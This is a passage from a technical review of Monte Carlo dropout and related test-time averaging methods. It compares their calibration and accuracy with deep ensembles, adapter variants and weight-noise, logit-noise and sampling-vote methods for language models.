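| Network without dropout, temperature-scaled | 87.0% | 2.7% | 0.410 | 0.198 |
| VOLTA | 87.7% | 1.0% | 0.391 | 0.195 |

Monte Carlo dropout had a lower ECE than the temperature-scaled network, but a slightly higher cross-entropy and Brier score. The temperature-scaled network was trained without dropout, so the comparison mixes the effects of training with dropout and averaging over masks. Ray and Srivastava do not report applying temperature scaling to the dropout average. The ECE for Monte Carlo dropout is also in doubt, because the paper's text twice puts it above 4%, while the table gives 1.9%.

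A second experiment in the paper comes closer to isolating the effect of the masks. Ray and Srivastava added terms to their classifier's training loss, then ran the same trained model with dropout on and off. Both runs used temperature scaling. The ECE was 2.4% with random masks and 2.5% without them, and the cross-entropy was 0.411 with them and 0.413 without. Neither difference was statistically significant.

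This suggests that random masks add little once both predictors have a suitable temperature, which agrees with the earlier result that tuning the temperature removed the full-rate mask average's advantage in language modelling. The evidence is weak, because three training runs can reveal only large differences, the drop rate was only 10%, and the masks affected only a small network on top of a fixed image model. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the full model used random masks, since another passage describes the version without them as the default.

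#### More varied masks

Ray and Srivastava describe a different explanation in their survey of earlier work. In 2019, Zhang, Dalca and Sabuncu attributed the poor calibration of Monte Carlo dropout to masked networks that are too similar. Their remedy was structured dropout, which drops whole blocks of neighbouring activations, whole channels (the outputs of one image filter) or whole layers.

Under Rahaman and Thiery's formula, the more the members disagree, the less confident their average is relative to them. Structured dropout should therefore improve calibration if ordinary masks leave the average overconfident. The averages for the networks in Njieutcheu Tassi's table were already underconfident, so more disagreement would probably have worsened their calibration unless it also made the members more confident or less accurate.

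### Averaging logits instead of probabilities

Averaging logits often reduces confidence less than averaging probabilities does. If two masks give a class probabilities of 0.5 and 0.999, the average probability is 0.75, but averaging the logits gives 0.97. Averaged logits can therefore give a more confident prediction than the members do on average, so the confidence inequality does not hold for them.

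Averaging logits across masks can also give a less confident prediction than averaging probabilities. With two classes, if three masks give class A logit differences of 1, 1 and −2, the average difference is zero, which gives class A a probability of 0.50. Averaging the three probabilities instead gives 0.53.

In Njieutcheu Tassi's experiments, averaging logits always gave the higher mean confidence. The larger networks were the same as before, again with 100 masks and no mention of temperature scaling.

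| Dataset | ECE, dropout off | ECE, averaged probabilities | ECE, averaged logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.1% | 15.2% | 8.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.7% | 17.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST | 0.7% | 3.9% | 1.9% |
| German traffic signs | 3.9% | 3.5% | 1.9% |

Accuracy was almost identical for the two averages. Averaging logits gave more confident predictions than averaging probabilities, which lowered the ECE on all four datasets because the averaged probabilities were underconfident, but it beat the dropout-off pass only on traffic signs. If the network is overconfident, the extra confidence could increase the ECE instead. A temperature is still needed after averaging logits. In the example with two calibrated masks, both averages give 0.8 where the masks agree and 0.5 where they disagree, so they are equally underconfident.

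### Shifted data and unfamiliar inputs

Networks tend to be more overconfident on test data farther from the training data, which leaves more overconfidence for averaging to correct. Rahaman and Thiery sorted CIFAR-10 test images by their distance from the nearest training image, using features from a network trained without labels. Overconfidence increased with distance, regardless of how much mixup they used in training.

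Averaging can still make calibration worse on shifted data if the members are not overconfident enough. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with strong mixup and tested them on images with added Gaussian noise. Single networks had an accuracy of 59.4% and an ECE of 6.6%. Averaging their predictions raised accuracy to 64.6% but also raised the ECE to 15.1%. Scaling the average reduced the ECE to 1.7% and lowered the cross-entropy from 1.145 to 1.059.

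This result is encouraging for temperature scaling because Rahaman and Thiery drew their held-out images from the ordinary training data. But they tested only one kind of noise and used separately trained networks rather than random masks. Temperature scaling also applies the same temperature to every input, so a temperature that corrects underconfidence on familiar images can increase overconfidence on images less like the training data.

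Disagreement among masks can help flag errors or unfamiliar inputs even when the probabilities are unreliable, because a warning only has to rank inputs correctly. In Njieutcheu Tassi's larger CIFAR-10 network, averaging lowered mean confidence from 88% to 36% on images from CIFAR-100, but only from 96% to 83% on CIFAR-10 images that the network classified correctly. This made unfamiliar images easier to detect, although the probabilities on ordinary test images became less reliable. The variance among masks can also be too small. Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Novel Regression Loss for Non-Parametric Uncertainty Optimization* that training with dropout and squared error minimises this variance along with the error of the average, so masked networks can agree closely even where the right answer is uncertain.

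## How does it compare with averaging separately trained networks?

A *deep ensemble* averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starts. It usually has lower error than a mask average, because the masked networks all come from one training run and share any flaws that run produced. It also takes several times as much computation to train.

### Two sources of variance

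Training is random too. It begins with random weights and goes through the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. Let f be the output for a fixed input under a random training run and a random mask. The law of total variance splits its variance into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{run}}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_m(f)\bigr]}_{V} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{run}}\bigl(\mathbb{E}_m[f]\bigr)}_{B}.$$

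V is the mask variance, averaged over training runs. B is the variance of the mask average from one run to another. If we train M networks independently and average K masks on each, the expected squared error is

$$(\mu - y)^2 + \frac{B}{M} + \frac{V}{MK},$$

where μ is the mean output over all runs and masks. More masks reduce only the last term. The first term remains even with unlimited networks, because every run uses the same data and the same design.

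Suppose there are two equally likely training runs, each with two equally likely masks. The first run's masks give outputs of 3 and 5, the second run's give 7 and 9, and the true value is 5. Then μ is 6, V is 1 and B is 4.

| Predictor | Passes | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One network, one mask | 1 | 6.0 |
| One network, ten masks | 10 | 5.1 |
| One network, exact average over masks | – | 5.0 |
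| Two networks, one mask each | 2 | 3.5 |
| Ten networks, one mask each | 10 | 1.5 |

Here, one pass through each of two networks gives lower error than any number of passes through one network. In general, M networks with one mask each have lower error than the exact mask average of a single network if M is more than 1 + V/B. If V is nine times B, that takes more than ten networks. Deep ensembles usually run with dropout off, which removes the V term.

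For other convex losses, Jensen's inequality applies a second time. Averaging the mask-averaged predictions of several networks gives a loss no higher than the mean of those predictions' individual losses.

### How much do masked networks differ?

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from several random starts. They then made variants of each network in four ways, including dropout with a randomly chosen keep probability, and counted how often a variant picked a different class from the original. The variants behaved much like the network they came from. Networks from different starts had almost unrelated weights and combined accuracy with disagreement much better than the variants did. The difference was larger on harder problems and with more powerful networks.

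Disagreement between networks has to be judged alongside their accuracy, because damaging a network also makes it disagree with the original. Suppose a network classifies images into ten classes with 90% accuracy, and a variant of it has 85% accuracy. Fort and colleagues' formulas give a disagreement of 5.6% if the variant changes some of the original's answers at random, and 23% if the two networks' mistakes are unrelated. Disagreement between even separately trained networks stayed below the upper limit set by unrelated mistakes, so they share some errors.

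### Early comparisons

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) compared ensembles of five networks with published Monte Carlo dropout results on ten regression datasets. Dropout had the lower root mean squared error on eight of them, and the ensemble had the lower negative log-likelihood on eight. Many of the differences are within the margins of error.

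These results don't isolate the effect of separate training, because each network in the ensemble predicted a variance as well as a mean and was trained to minimise the negative log-likelihood instead of the squared error. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues think this is why the ensemble's squared errors were slightly worse.

Their classification results favour the ensemble more clearly. On MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the ensemble had lower error, cross-entropy and Brier score than dropout with the same number of passes. On ImageNet, where they did not test dropout, the error fell from 22.2% for one network to 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten. Averaging five networks gave 88% of the reduction in Brier score from averaging ten, close to the 89% expected from the factor 1 − 1/K.

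### Comparing methods at their best temperature

Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020) argue in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that one should compare log-likelihoods only after tuning each method's temperature. Log-likelihood, which is minus the cross-entropy, penalises a method for overconfidence or underconfidence that adjusting the temperature could correct, so the ranking at the default temperature can be arbitrary. In the earlier example with two calibrated masks, tuning lowered the average's cross-entropy from 0.43 to 0.37. Another method with a tuned cross-entropy of 0.40 would beat the untuned average but lose to the tuned one.

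They call the log-likelihood at the best temperature the *calibrated log-likelihood*. To compute it without setting aside training data, they take these steps:

1. Split the test set at random into two halves.
2. Find the best temperature on each half and use it to score the other half.
3. Repeat this with five random splits and average the results.

At the default temperature, dropout and several other approximate Bayesian methods looked better than ordinary networks. Tuning the temperature made most of these differences much smaller. On CIFAR-10, it brought an ordinary wide residual network (WideResNet) close to the dropout average.

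#### The deep ensemble equivalent score

A difference in log-likelihood is hard to interpret, because its typical size varies with the dataset and the network. Ashukha and colleagues therefore convert it into a number of networks. The *deep ensemble equivalent* of a method with K passes is the size of the smallest deep ensemble that performs at least as well:

$$\mathrm{DEE}(K) = \min\bigl\{\, l \ge 1 : \mathrm{CLL}_{\text{ensemble}}(l) \ge \mathrm{CLL}_{\text{method}}(K) \,\bigr\},$$

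where CLL is the mean calibrated log-likelihood. They measure it for whole numbers of networks and draw straight lines between these points. If one network scores −0.80 and two score −0.70, a method that scores −0.75 has an equivalent of 1.5. To make the scale reliable, they trained more than a thousand networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

They tested dropout on two types of network, WideResNet and VGG16, an older convolutional design. The table gives cross-entropies at the best temperature.

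| Network and dataset | One ordinary network | 100 masks | Ten networks | Equivalent of 100 masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.148 | 1.1 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 1.087 | 1.084 | 0.794 | 1.1 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.125 | 0.117 | 0.095 | 1.4 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.797 | 0.751 | 0.595 | 1.5 |

Two separately trained networks beat 100 masks in all four cases. More masks would not change this, because dropout's score had almost stopped rising by 100. For WideResNet on CIFAR-100, it was 1.3 with five masks, 1.4 with ten, and 1.5 with 50 and with 100. The split of the variance predicts this plateau, since extra masks reduce V/K but leave B unchanged.

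The ordinary VGG16 networks were also trained with dropout, so the VGG16 results also compare averaging over masks with switching dropout off at test time. On CIFAR-100, averaging 100 masks gave a cross-entropy of 1.084, which is much lower than the 1.176 for a single mask but only 0.003 lower than the 1.087 for a network with dropout off.

Dropout shows a real advantage with WideResNet, but part of it may come from longer training rather than from the masks. The networks with dropout trained for 400 passes through the data, while those without it trained for 300.

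Random changes to the image worked better than random masks. Averaging an ordinary VGG16's predictions over ten random crops and reflections of each CIFAR-10 image lowered its cross-entropy from 0.223 to 0.174, while averaging over ten random masks gave 0.224.

### What each method costs

Averaging over K dropout masks takes one training run and K forward passes per prediction. A deep ensemble of K networks also takes K passes per prediction, but it requires K training runs and K stored copies of the weights. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, gives five networks as a common choice, and *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) notes that using more than ten adds little.

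If two separately trained networks can replace many masks, they use less computation overall once they have made enough predictions. In Ashukha and colleagues' study, an ordinary WideResNet went through 50,000 training images 300 times. If training on an image takes about as much computation as three forward passes, that is equivalent to 45 million passes. The dropout version trained for longer and took the equivalent of 60 million. Training two ordinary networks therefore takes 30 million more passes than training one dropout network, but each prediction takes 98 fewer passes than with 100 masks. The two networks use less computation overall after about 300,000 predictions. Compared with ten masks, which perform nearly as well as 100, they use less after about 4 million.

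Two comparisons from 2026 look better for dropout, though the two methods don't use the same total computation in either one. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports the time each method takes to label every pixel of an image. The Dice score measures how much the predicted and true regions overlap, so higher is better.

| Method | Time | Dice score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 masks | 0.47 s | 0.792 | 4.2% |
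| 30 masks | 1.42 s | 0.791 | 4.4% |
| Two networks | 1.37 s | 0.768 | 3.2% |
| Five networks | 3.90 s | 0.771 | 3.1% |

When both methods took about 1.4 seconds, dropout had the better Dice score and the two networks had the better calibration. But each network in the ensemble took about 0.7 seconds, while each dropout pass took 0.05. Passes through the same kind of network should take about the same time, so these times probably include something else, such as loading the weights. Running a network on six randomly altered copies of the image took 0.86 seconds and identified likely errors better than either method.

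*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) trained networks to predict the results of simulated crashes of a car's bumper beam. An ensemble of ten networks predicted more accurately than Monte Carlo dropout with learned drop rates, but took ten times as much computation to train. The ensemble's uncertainty ranges were far too narrow, while dropout's ranges contained all the true values. The spread of the ten networks' predictions reflects only B, so it doesn't include any error that all ten share.

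Full coverage is only weak evidence that dropout's ranges were the right width, since very wide ranges would also contain every true value. The evidence also comes from a single component with two adjustable design variables. According to the study, the ensemble's members might differ more on a more varied problem.

### Making masked networks differ more

Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues (2020), in *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, attribute dropout's weakness to its constantly changing masks. Every unit has to work with every other unit, which makes the masked networks' predictions similar. Their method, Masksembles, instead uses a few fixed masks throughout training and testing:

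1. Choose the number of masks N, the number of active units M in each mask, and a scale S of at least 1.
2. For each mask, pick M active units at random from M × S positions.
3. Remove any position that no mask uses.
4. Apply one randomly chosen mask to each example during training.
5. At test time, run the network once with each mask and average the predictions.

With four masks, each masked network receives about a quarter of the training steps, whereas most masked networks in ordinary dropout receive none.

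The scale S controls how much the masks overlap. Two masks share M/S units on average, or about 1/(2S − 1) of the units that either mask uses. At S = 1 the masks are identical and the method gives one ordinary network. As S grows, the overlap shrinks toward zero and the method approaches a deep ensemble. If the number of masks grows without limit instead, the method becomes ordinary dropout with a drop rate of 1 − 1/S.

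Durasov and colleagues compared the methods using four passes for each average. The Masksembles figures for ImageNet are for the most accurate setting.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Size | Training time | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet ECE | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 89% | 1× | 10 min | 71% | 7% | 50 h |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90% | 1× | 12 min | 69% | 3% | 80 h |
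| Masksembles | 92% | 2.3× | 16 min | 72% | 3% | 55 h |
| Four networks | 92% | 4× | 40 min | 74% | 2% | 200 h |

On CIFAR-10, Masksembles matched the deep ensemble's accuracy, but its network was 2.3 times the size of the dropout network, which may explain part of its advantage over dropout. On ImageNet, all the methods except the deep ensemble used a network of the original size. Masksembles was still better than dropout, but its accuracy was closer to that of one network than to that of four. When the masks overlapped even less, its accuracy fell to 70%, because each mask kept fewer units.

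Another approach replaces dropout's zeros with learned weights. In *Ensemble Model Patching*, Chang, Yao and colleagues (2019) learn five versions of the weights in the batch normalisation and output layers and mix them at random, while the rest of the network stays the same. With an 18-layer residual network on ImageNet, the best variant of the method had an accuracy of 67.1% and an ECE of 1.7%, compared with 65.9% and 7.6% for dropout. It needed 18% more weights, far fewer than a second network would add.

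#### Combining dropout with a deep ensemble

One can also train several networks with dropout and average masked passes from all of them. Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander (2022), in *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles*, compared 50 such networks, each run with one random mask, to 50 networks trained without dropout. Each ensemble needed 50 passes.

| Test images | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with dropout | Cross-entropy, ordinary | Cross-entropy, with dropout |
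|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 90.8% | 0.339 | 0.301 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.8% | 68.5% | 1.477 | 1.167 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 78.5% | 76.3% | 0.647 | 0.713 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 49.3% | 48.4% | 2.067 | 2.115 |

Dropout helped on clean images and hurt on images with added noise, blur and other damage. The improvement on clean images probably comes from training with dropout rather than from using masks at test time. With 50 networks, the masks contribute only V/50 to the squared error, so using more masks per network can hardly help. Balabanov and colleagues found only minor changes when they used more. A direct test would be to run the same networks with dropout off.

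### Can one larger network do the same?

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) objects that a deep ensemble is usually compared with one of its own members, although the same resources could train a single larger network. For example, doubling the width of every hidden layer gives a network about four times as many weights, roughly the total in an ensemble of four.

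On CIFAR-10, averaging four 18-layer residual networks gave nearly the same Brier score as using one wider network, 0.084. Both methods improved on a single small network for mostly the same images, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the same way, the Brier scores were again nearly equal and the correlation was 0.76. The networks in the ensemble therefore disagreed mostly on images that a larger network would also handle better.

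Abe and colleagues also tested whether ensembles perform unusually well on unfamiliar data. They plotted the error of many networks on familiar images against their error on shifted ones, and single networks and deep ensembles followed the same trend. Monte Carlo dropout gave no extra robustness either.

This shows that a larger network can match an ensemble, but not that it always takes fewer resources. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that such a network can be difficult to find and train, and they still consider ensembles a reliable way to improve predictions. *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020) found that, with the total number of weights fixed, splitting one wide network into several independent thinner ones improves performance once that total is large enough.

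The objection is stronger for mask averages, which gain less from each pass. In Ashukha and colleagues' tests, averaging over 100 masks matched averaging at most one and a half separately trained networks. A network that needs ten times as much computation per pass would still make predictions with a tenth of the computation that 100 masks need, though it would take more computation to train and more memory to store.

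## What do random perturbations do to language models at test time?

Random dropout masks lower language models' accuracy only slightly on average, but they lower some models' accuracy a lot. Averaging over masks in fine-tuned models improves their probabilities a little and hardly changes their accuracy. Methods that generate many perturbed answers and take a vote achieve much larger gains. Most of those gains come from the vote, since noise in the weights, noise in the output and ordinary random sampling perform about equally well on capable models.

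### Pretraining without dropout

A language model predicts the probability of each possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word, based on the text so far. Developers first *pretrain* it on a large collection of text, and may then *fine-tune* it on a smaller set of examples from one task.

Dropout used to be standard in pretraining. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, list a drop rate of 10% for BERT, GPT-2 and T5, all from around 2019, and note no reported dropout for more recent open models such as LLaMA. Pretraining now typically goes through the text only once, which gives a model little chance to overfit, so there is little for dropout to prevent.

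To test whether dropout still helps, Liu and colleagues pretrained BERT and two sizes of Pythia at several drop rates. The models trained without dropout predicted held-out text better and did better on tests of grammar and, after fine-tuning, question answering. Using dropout only during the first 35% of training was also worse than using none. The largest model had 1.4 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

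A language model pretrained without dropout has not learned to work with units missing, so its masked networks, and their average, may perform poorly. Unlike pretraining, fine-tuning often goes through a small dataset several times. Liu and colleagues turned dropout on for fine-tuning, even in models pretrained without it.

### What a single mask costs

In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) tested dropout on 19 language models with 4 million to 355 million weights. They fine-tuned each model on 800 true-or-false questions and tested it on 200 more. For half of the questions, the model judged whether an answer to a question about a Wikipedia passage was correct, and for the other half it judged a possible continuation of an everyday scene. They ran each model on the test questions 100 times with dropout off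 and 100 times with random masks at a 10% drop rate.

Ten of the 19 models were less accurate with masks. These five lost the most:

| Model | Accuracy, dropout off | Mean accuracy of single passes |
|---|---|---|
| roberta-base-squad2 | 73.5% | 49.7% |
| albert-base-v2 | 64.0% | 48.9% |
| deberta-v3-base | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| electra-base-discriminator | 73.5% | 67.3% |
| spanbert-base-cased | 74.5% | 70.1% |

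Mean accuracy over all 19 models fell by only 1.4 points, from 65.6% to 64.2%. The five models in the table lost 12 points on average, so the other 14 must have gained about 2 points on average. Two points is four of the 200 test questions, so small changes in either direction mean little. With dropout off, every pass should give the same answers, but the accuracy of albert-base-v2 varied between passes with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so some dropout probably stayed on.

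Caiado and Hahsler computed the accuracy of each of the 100 passes and averaged those accuracies. They did not average the predictions, so their results show how much one random mask lowers accuracy but leave out any benefit from averaging. They advise against Monte Carlo dropout for models specialised in one task, but averaging predictions over many masks could be more accurate than using a single mask.

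The accuracy of roberta-base-squad2 was 49.7%, no better than guessing, and its standard deviation between passes was 3.1 points, close to the 3.5 points that 200 coin tosses would give. If each question gets its own mask, as in standard software, this variation implies that the share of masks answering a question correctly had a mean of about one half and a standard deviation of 0.23 across questions. A vote over masks would help on questions where the share is above one half and hurt where it is below, but the published figures do not show how many questions fall on each side.

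Caiado and Hahsler also conclude that dropout harms factual recall much more than reasoning. When they raised the drop rate to 60%, mean accuracy fell from 79.2% to 53.3% on the Wikipedia questions and went from 49.2% to 49.7% on the everyday scenes. But guessing gets half of the everyday-scene questions right, so the models had not learned the reasoning task and dropout could not make them worse at it.

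### Averaging over masks in adapters

Some recent work does evaluate the averaged prediction, mostly in models fine-tuned with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA). LoRA freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and adds a small trainable correction:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

B is a tall, narrow matrix with r columns, and A is a short, wide one with r rows, where r is the *rank*. Together they form an *adapter*. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while B and A contain 65,536 in total at rank 8. Dropout inside the adapter leaves the pretrained part of the model intact.

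In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on six sets of multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. The table gives averages over the six sets.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary adapter | 85.1% | 12.1% | 0.73 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 85.2% | 11.2% | 0.67 |
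| Several adapters trained separately | 85.8% | 10.2% | 0.56 |
| Learned rank masks | 85.1% | 4.1% | 0.43 |

Fine-tuned adapters are badly overconfident, so they should benefit from averaging. Dropout lowered cross-entropy on five of the six datasets, but only slightly, and averaging separately trained adapters lowered it about three times as much. The comparison leaves out temperature scaling, so a single adapter with a tuned temperature might have done as well as the dropout average.

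The last row is Zhang and colleagues' own method. The product BA is a sum of r simple matrices, each made from one column of B and one row of A. They put a random 0 or 1 in front of each term:

$$W = W_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{r} z_j\, b_j a_j.$$

Training adjusts the probability that each mask entry z_j is 1, using the same smooth replacement for the mask as *Concrete Dropout*. At test time, the method averages predictions over ten masks. Testing on one dataset took 810 seconds, compared with 104 seconds for an ordinary adapter.

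Averaging may account for only part of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues also replaced each random z_j with its learned probability and describe the results as still competitive. This replacement corresponds to the pass with dropout off and takes about as long as an ordinary adapter. Training with masks does not help by itself. DropLoRA, an earlier method that masks the same terms at a fixed rate in training and then turns the masks off, had a mean cross-entropy of 0.84, worse than an ordinary adapter. Averaging over ten masks that each removed a fixed number of terms at random did worse than using the learned probabilities.

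*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) compares Monte Carlo dropout with a learned distribution over adapter weights on a larger, 14-billion-weight model. On competition mathematics problems, dropout had a cross-entropy of 2.10 and an accuracy of 50.0%, while the learned distribution had 0.51 and 51.1%. Both methods average several random passes, so the comparison shows that dropout is a poor way to randomise an adapter, but it doesn't show whether turning dropout off would be better.

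*RewardUQ* (2026) describes a way to reduce compute by putting dropout just before the output layer of a fine-tuned model, so that only that layer has to run again for each mask. As shown earlier, running such a network with dropout off already gives the renormalised geometric mean of the masked predictions. The design instead uses the masks to estimate how uncertain the model is about the quality of an answer.

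Uncertainty can also be estimated without changing the model. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys uncertainty estimation methods and lists Monte Carlo dropout among those that need access to the weights and full training. Many methods that compare several sampled answers to the same question need neither. In tests of 21 methods, two that compare sampled answers had the best overall results.

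### RandOpt: random noise in the weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, add Gaussian noise to all the weights of a pretrained model. Their method, RandOpt, replaces ordinary fine-tuning with guessing and checking:

1. Make up to 5,000 perturbed copies of the model. Copy i has weights θ + σᵢεᵢ, where θ is the original weights, εᵢ contains an independent standard Gaussian number for each weight, and σᵢ is 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
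2. Run every copy on 200 examples of the task with known answers and record its accuracy.
3. Keep the 50 most accurate copies.
4. For a new question, generate an answer with each of the 50 and return the most common one.

The copies can all run in parallel, and storing a short random seed for each is enough to recreate it. But step 2 requires generating a million answers, and each new question requires generating 50.

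The gains can be large. RandOpt raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 10.8% to 63.6% on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to reach a target by writing an equation with given numbers. It raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 60.6% to 73.7% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 65.9% to 75.1% on short Python programs. The gain was only half a point on a task that involves putting the sentences of a story in order.

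With the same training computation, RandOpt mostly matched or beat standard fine-tuning by reinforcement learning. But RandOpt voted over 50 answers per question while the reinforcement-learning models gave only one, which Gan and Isola acknowledge puts those models at a disadvantage. An evolutionary search that also voted over 50 answers beat RandOpt on four of the seven tasks with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct.

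Some of the improvement comes from better formatting. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Gan and Isola compared the answers of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after RandOpt. On 19.0% of the questions, the original answer was right but in a format the automatic checker rejected. On another 12.3%, the original answer was wrong and RandOpt's was right.

#### Are there experts near the pretrained weights?

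Gan and Isola attribute the gains to a "thicket" of task experts around the weights of large models. They argue that a random step from the pretrained weights often produces a model that is better at some particular task, and that voting combines several such models.

As the Qwen models grew from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the share of perturbed copies that at least matched the original rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K and from 8% to 60% on Countdown. This shows that larger models tolerate noise much better, but it is weak evidence that some copies are experts. If noise changed a few answers at random, improving as many as it spoiled, about half of the copies would match or beat the original.

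They also argue that the copies are specialists, because those that did best on one task were often not the best on others. They measure this as one minus the average correlation between the copies' rankings on different tasks, and this value rose with model size. But the measure would also be high, about 1, if the copies were all equally good and differed only by chance, because their rankings on different tasks would then be unrelated.

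In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) tested whether the selected copies really are better. With OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on Countdown, the best copy beat the original by 11 points on the examples used for selection, but by only 2.4 points on new ones. Picking the top scorer from thousands of copies can produce such a gap by chance. If 5,000 models each answered correctly two thirds of the time, independently of each other, the best would score about 79% on 200 questions.

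On 200 new Countdown questions, the original model had an accuracy of 67.7%, random copies averaged 69.4% and selected copies averaged 69.7%. Selection therefore added only 0.3 points. On the whole test set, the original model had an accuracy of 66.6% and a vote of 50 selected copies reached 90.8%, so nearly all of the gain on this task came from the vote.

### Noise on the output alone

Dufour and colleagues then tested how much of the model they needed to perturb. On Countdown, adding noise to just one of the model's many stacked blocks gave much of the gain. Adding noise to a single component of the first block, such as one matrix, recovered at least 85% of the gain.

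Finally, they left all the weights alone and added noise only to the logits:

$$\ell_i = \ell + \sigma\varepsilon_i.$$

Here ℓ contains one logit and εᵢ one Gaussian number for each token in the vocabulary. The model picks the token with the highest perturbed logit at every step. Copy i uses the same εᵢ for every token it generates and for every question, so one copy might be slightly more likely to write "so" and less likely to write "but" in all its answers. Selection and voting work as in RandOpt.

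The table gives accuracies for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. All the methods except the original model and the weight average vote over 50 answers.

| Task | Original model | Weight noise | Logit noise | Sampling | Average of 50 copies' weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% | 68.4% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% | 87.6% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% | 62.0% |
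| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 38.0% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 49.8% | 36.5% |
| MBPP (Python programs) | 64.3% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.4% | 66.1% |
| ROCStories (sentence order) | 65.2% | 65.6% | 65.8% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| USPTO (types of chemical reaction) | 28.6% | 42.6% | 42.7% | 36.3% | 31.9% |

Logit noise matched or beat weight noise on five of the seven tasks, although its 50 copies were chosen from 1,000 and weight noise's from 5,000. With 50 chosen from 1,000, weight noise reached 74.7% on MATH-500. The test has 300 questions, so the difference between 81.3% and 80.7% is two questions.

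Dufour and colleagues also compared the methods in Gan and Isola's original setting, with 5,000 copies each. Across four models and seven tasks, logit noise was significantly better in three of the 28 comparisons, significantly worse in three, and not significantly different in the other 22. For models of up to 7 billion weights, the largest they tested, this is strong evidence that the gains do not require experts in weight space, though such experts may still exist.

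#### Ordinary sampling with a vote

The method in the "Sampling" column uses no perturbed copies or labelled examples. The model answers each question 50 times, drawing each token at random from its own probabilities, sharpened with a temperature of 0.7. Voting over these answers recovered most of the gain on the mathematical tasks.

Gan and Isola had reported much lower scores for sampling with the same model, 66.8% on Countdown and 61.5% on MATH-500. Dufour and colleagues got 92.0% on Countdown using Gan and Isola's released code, prompts and answer checker, so the difference probably comes from how each team set up sampling.

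A vote can beat the original model because many lines of reasoning may lead to the same answer. Suppose a model has four ways to start solving a problem. One has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a wrong answer, while the other three have 0.2 each and lead to the right one. Always choosing the most probable token gives the wrong answer. Random sampling gives the right answer 60% of the time, so a vote over many samples is nearly always right.

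Selection matters more for weaker models, whose most common answer is often wrong. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights had 12.5% accuracy on Countdown. Sampling with a vote reached 34.3% at the best temperature. Weight noise and logit noise, which also use selection, reached 37.4% and 37.5%.

Selection only works if a copy behaves similarly on the selection examples and on new questions. Weight noise and logit noise allow this because each copy keeps its noise. Sampling draws new random numbers for every token, so a run that did well on the selection examples is no more likely than any other run to do well on new questions.

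Keeping the same noise across steps can also do harm. Dufour and colleagues give an example in which a model must write A and then B. At each step, the correct token's logit is 0.4 higher than the other's. With new noise at each step, the model writes AB 36% of the time, more often than any other sequence. With the same noise at both steps, a copy whose noise strongly favours A writes AA, and one whose noise strongly favours B writes BB. AA and BB each occur 40% of the time and AB only 20%, so a wrong answer wins the vote.

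### Why weight noise acts like logit noise

A small change in the weights changes the logits almost linearly. For an input x,

$$\ell_{\theta+\sigma\varepsilon}(x) \approx \ell_\theta(x) + \sigma J(x)\,\varepsilon,$$

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. To this approximation, noise anywhere in the network amounts to adding noise to the logits.

To check this, Dufour and colleagues looked at positions in a text where weight noise changed the most probable token and counted how often the formula predicted the same new token.

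| Noise scale σ | Correctly predicted changes |
|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 94.7% |
| 0.001 | 89.7% |
| 0.002 | 75.9% |
| 0.004 | 47.2% |
| 0.006 | 25.3% |

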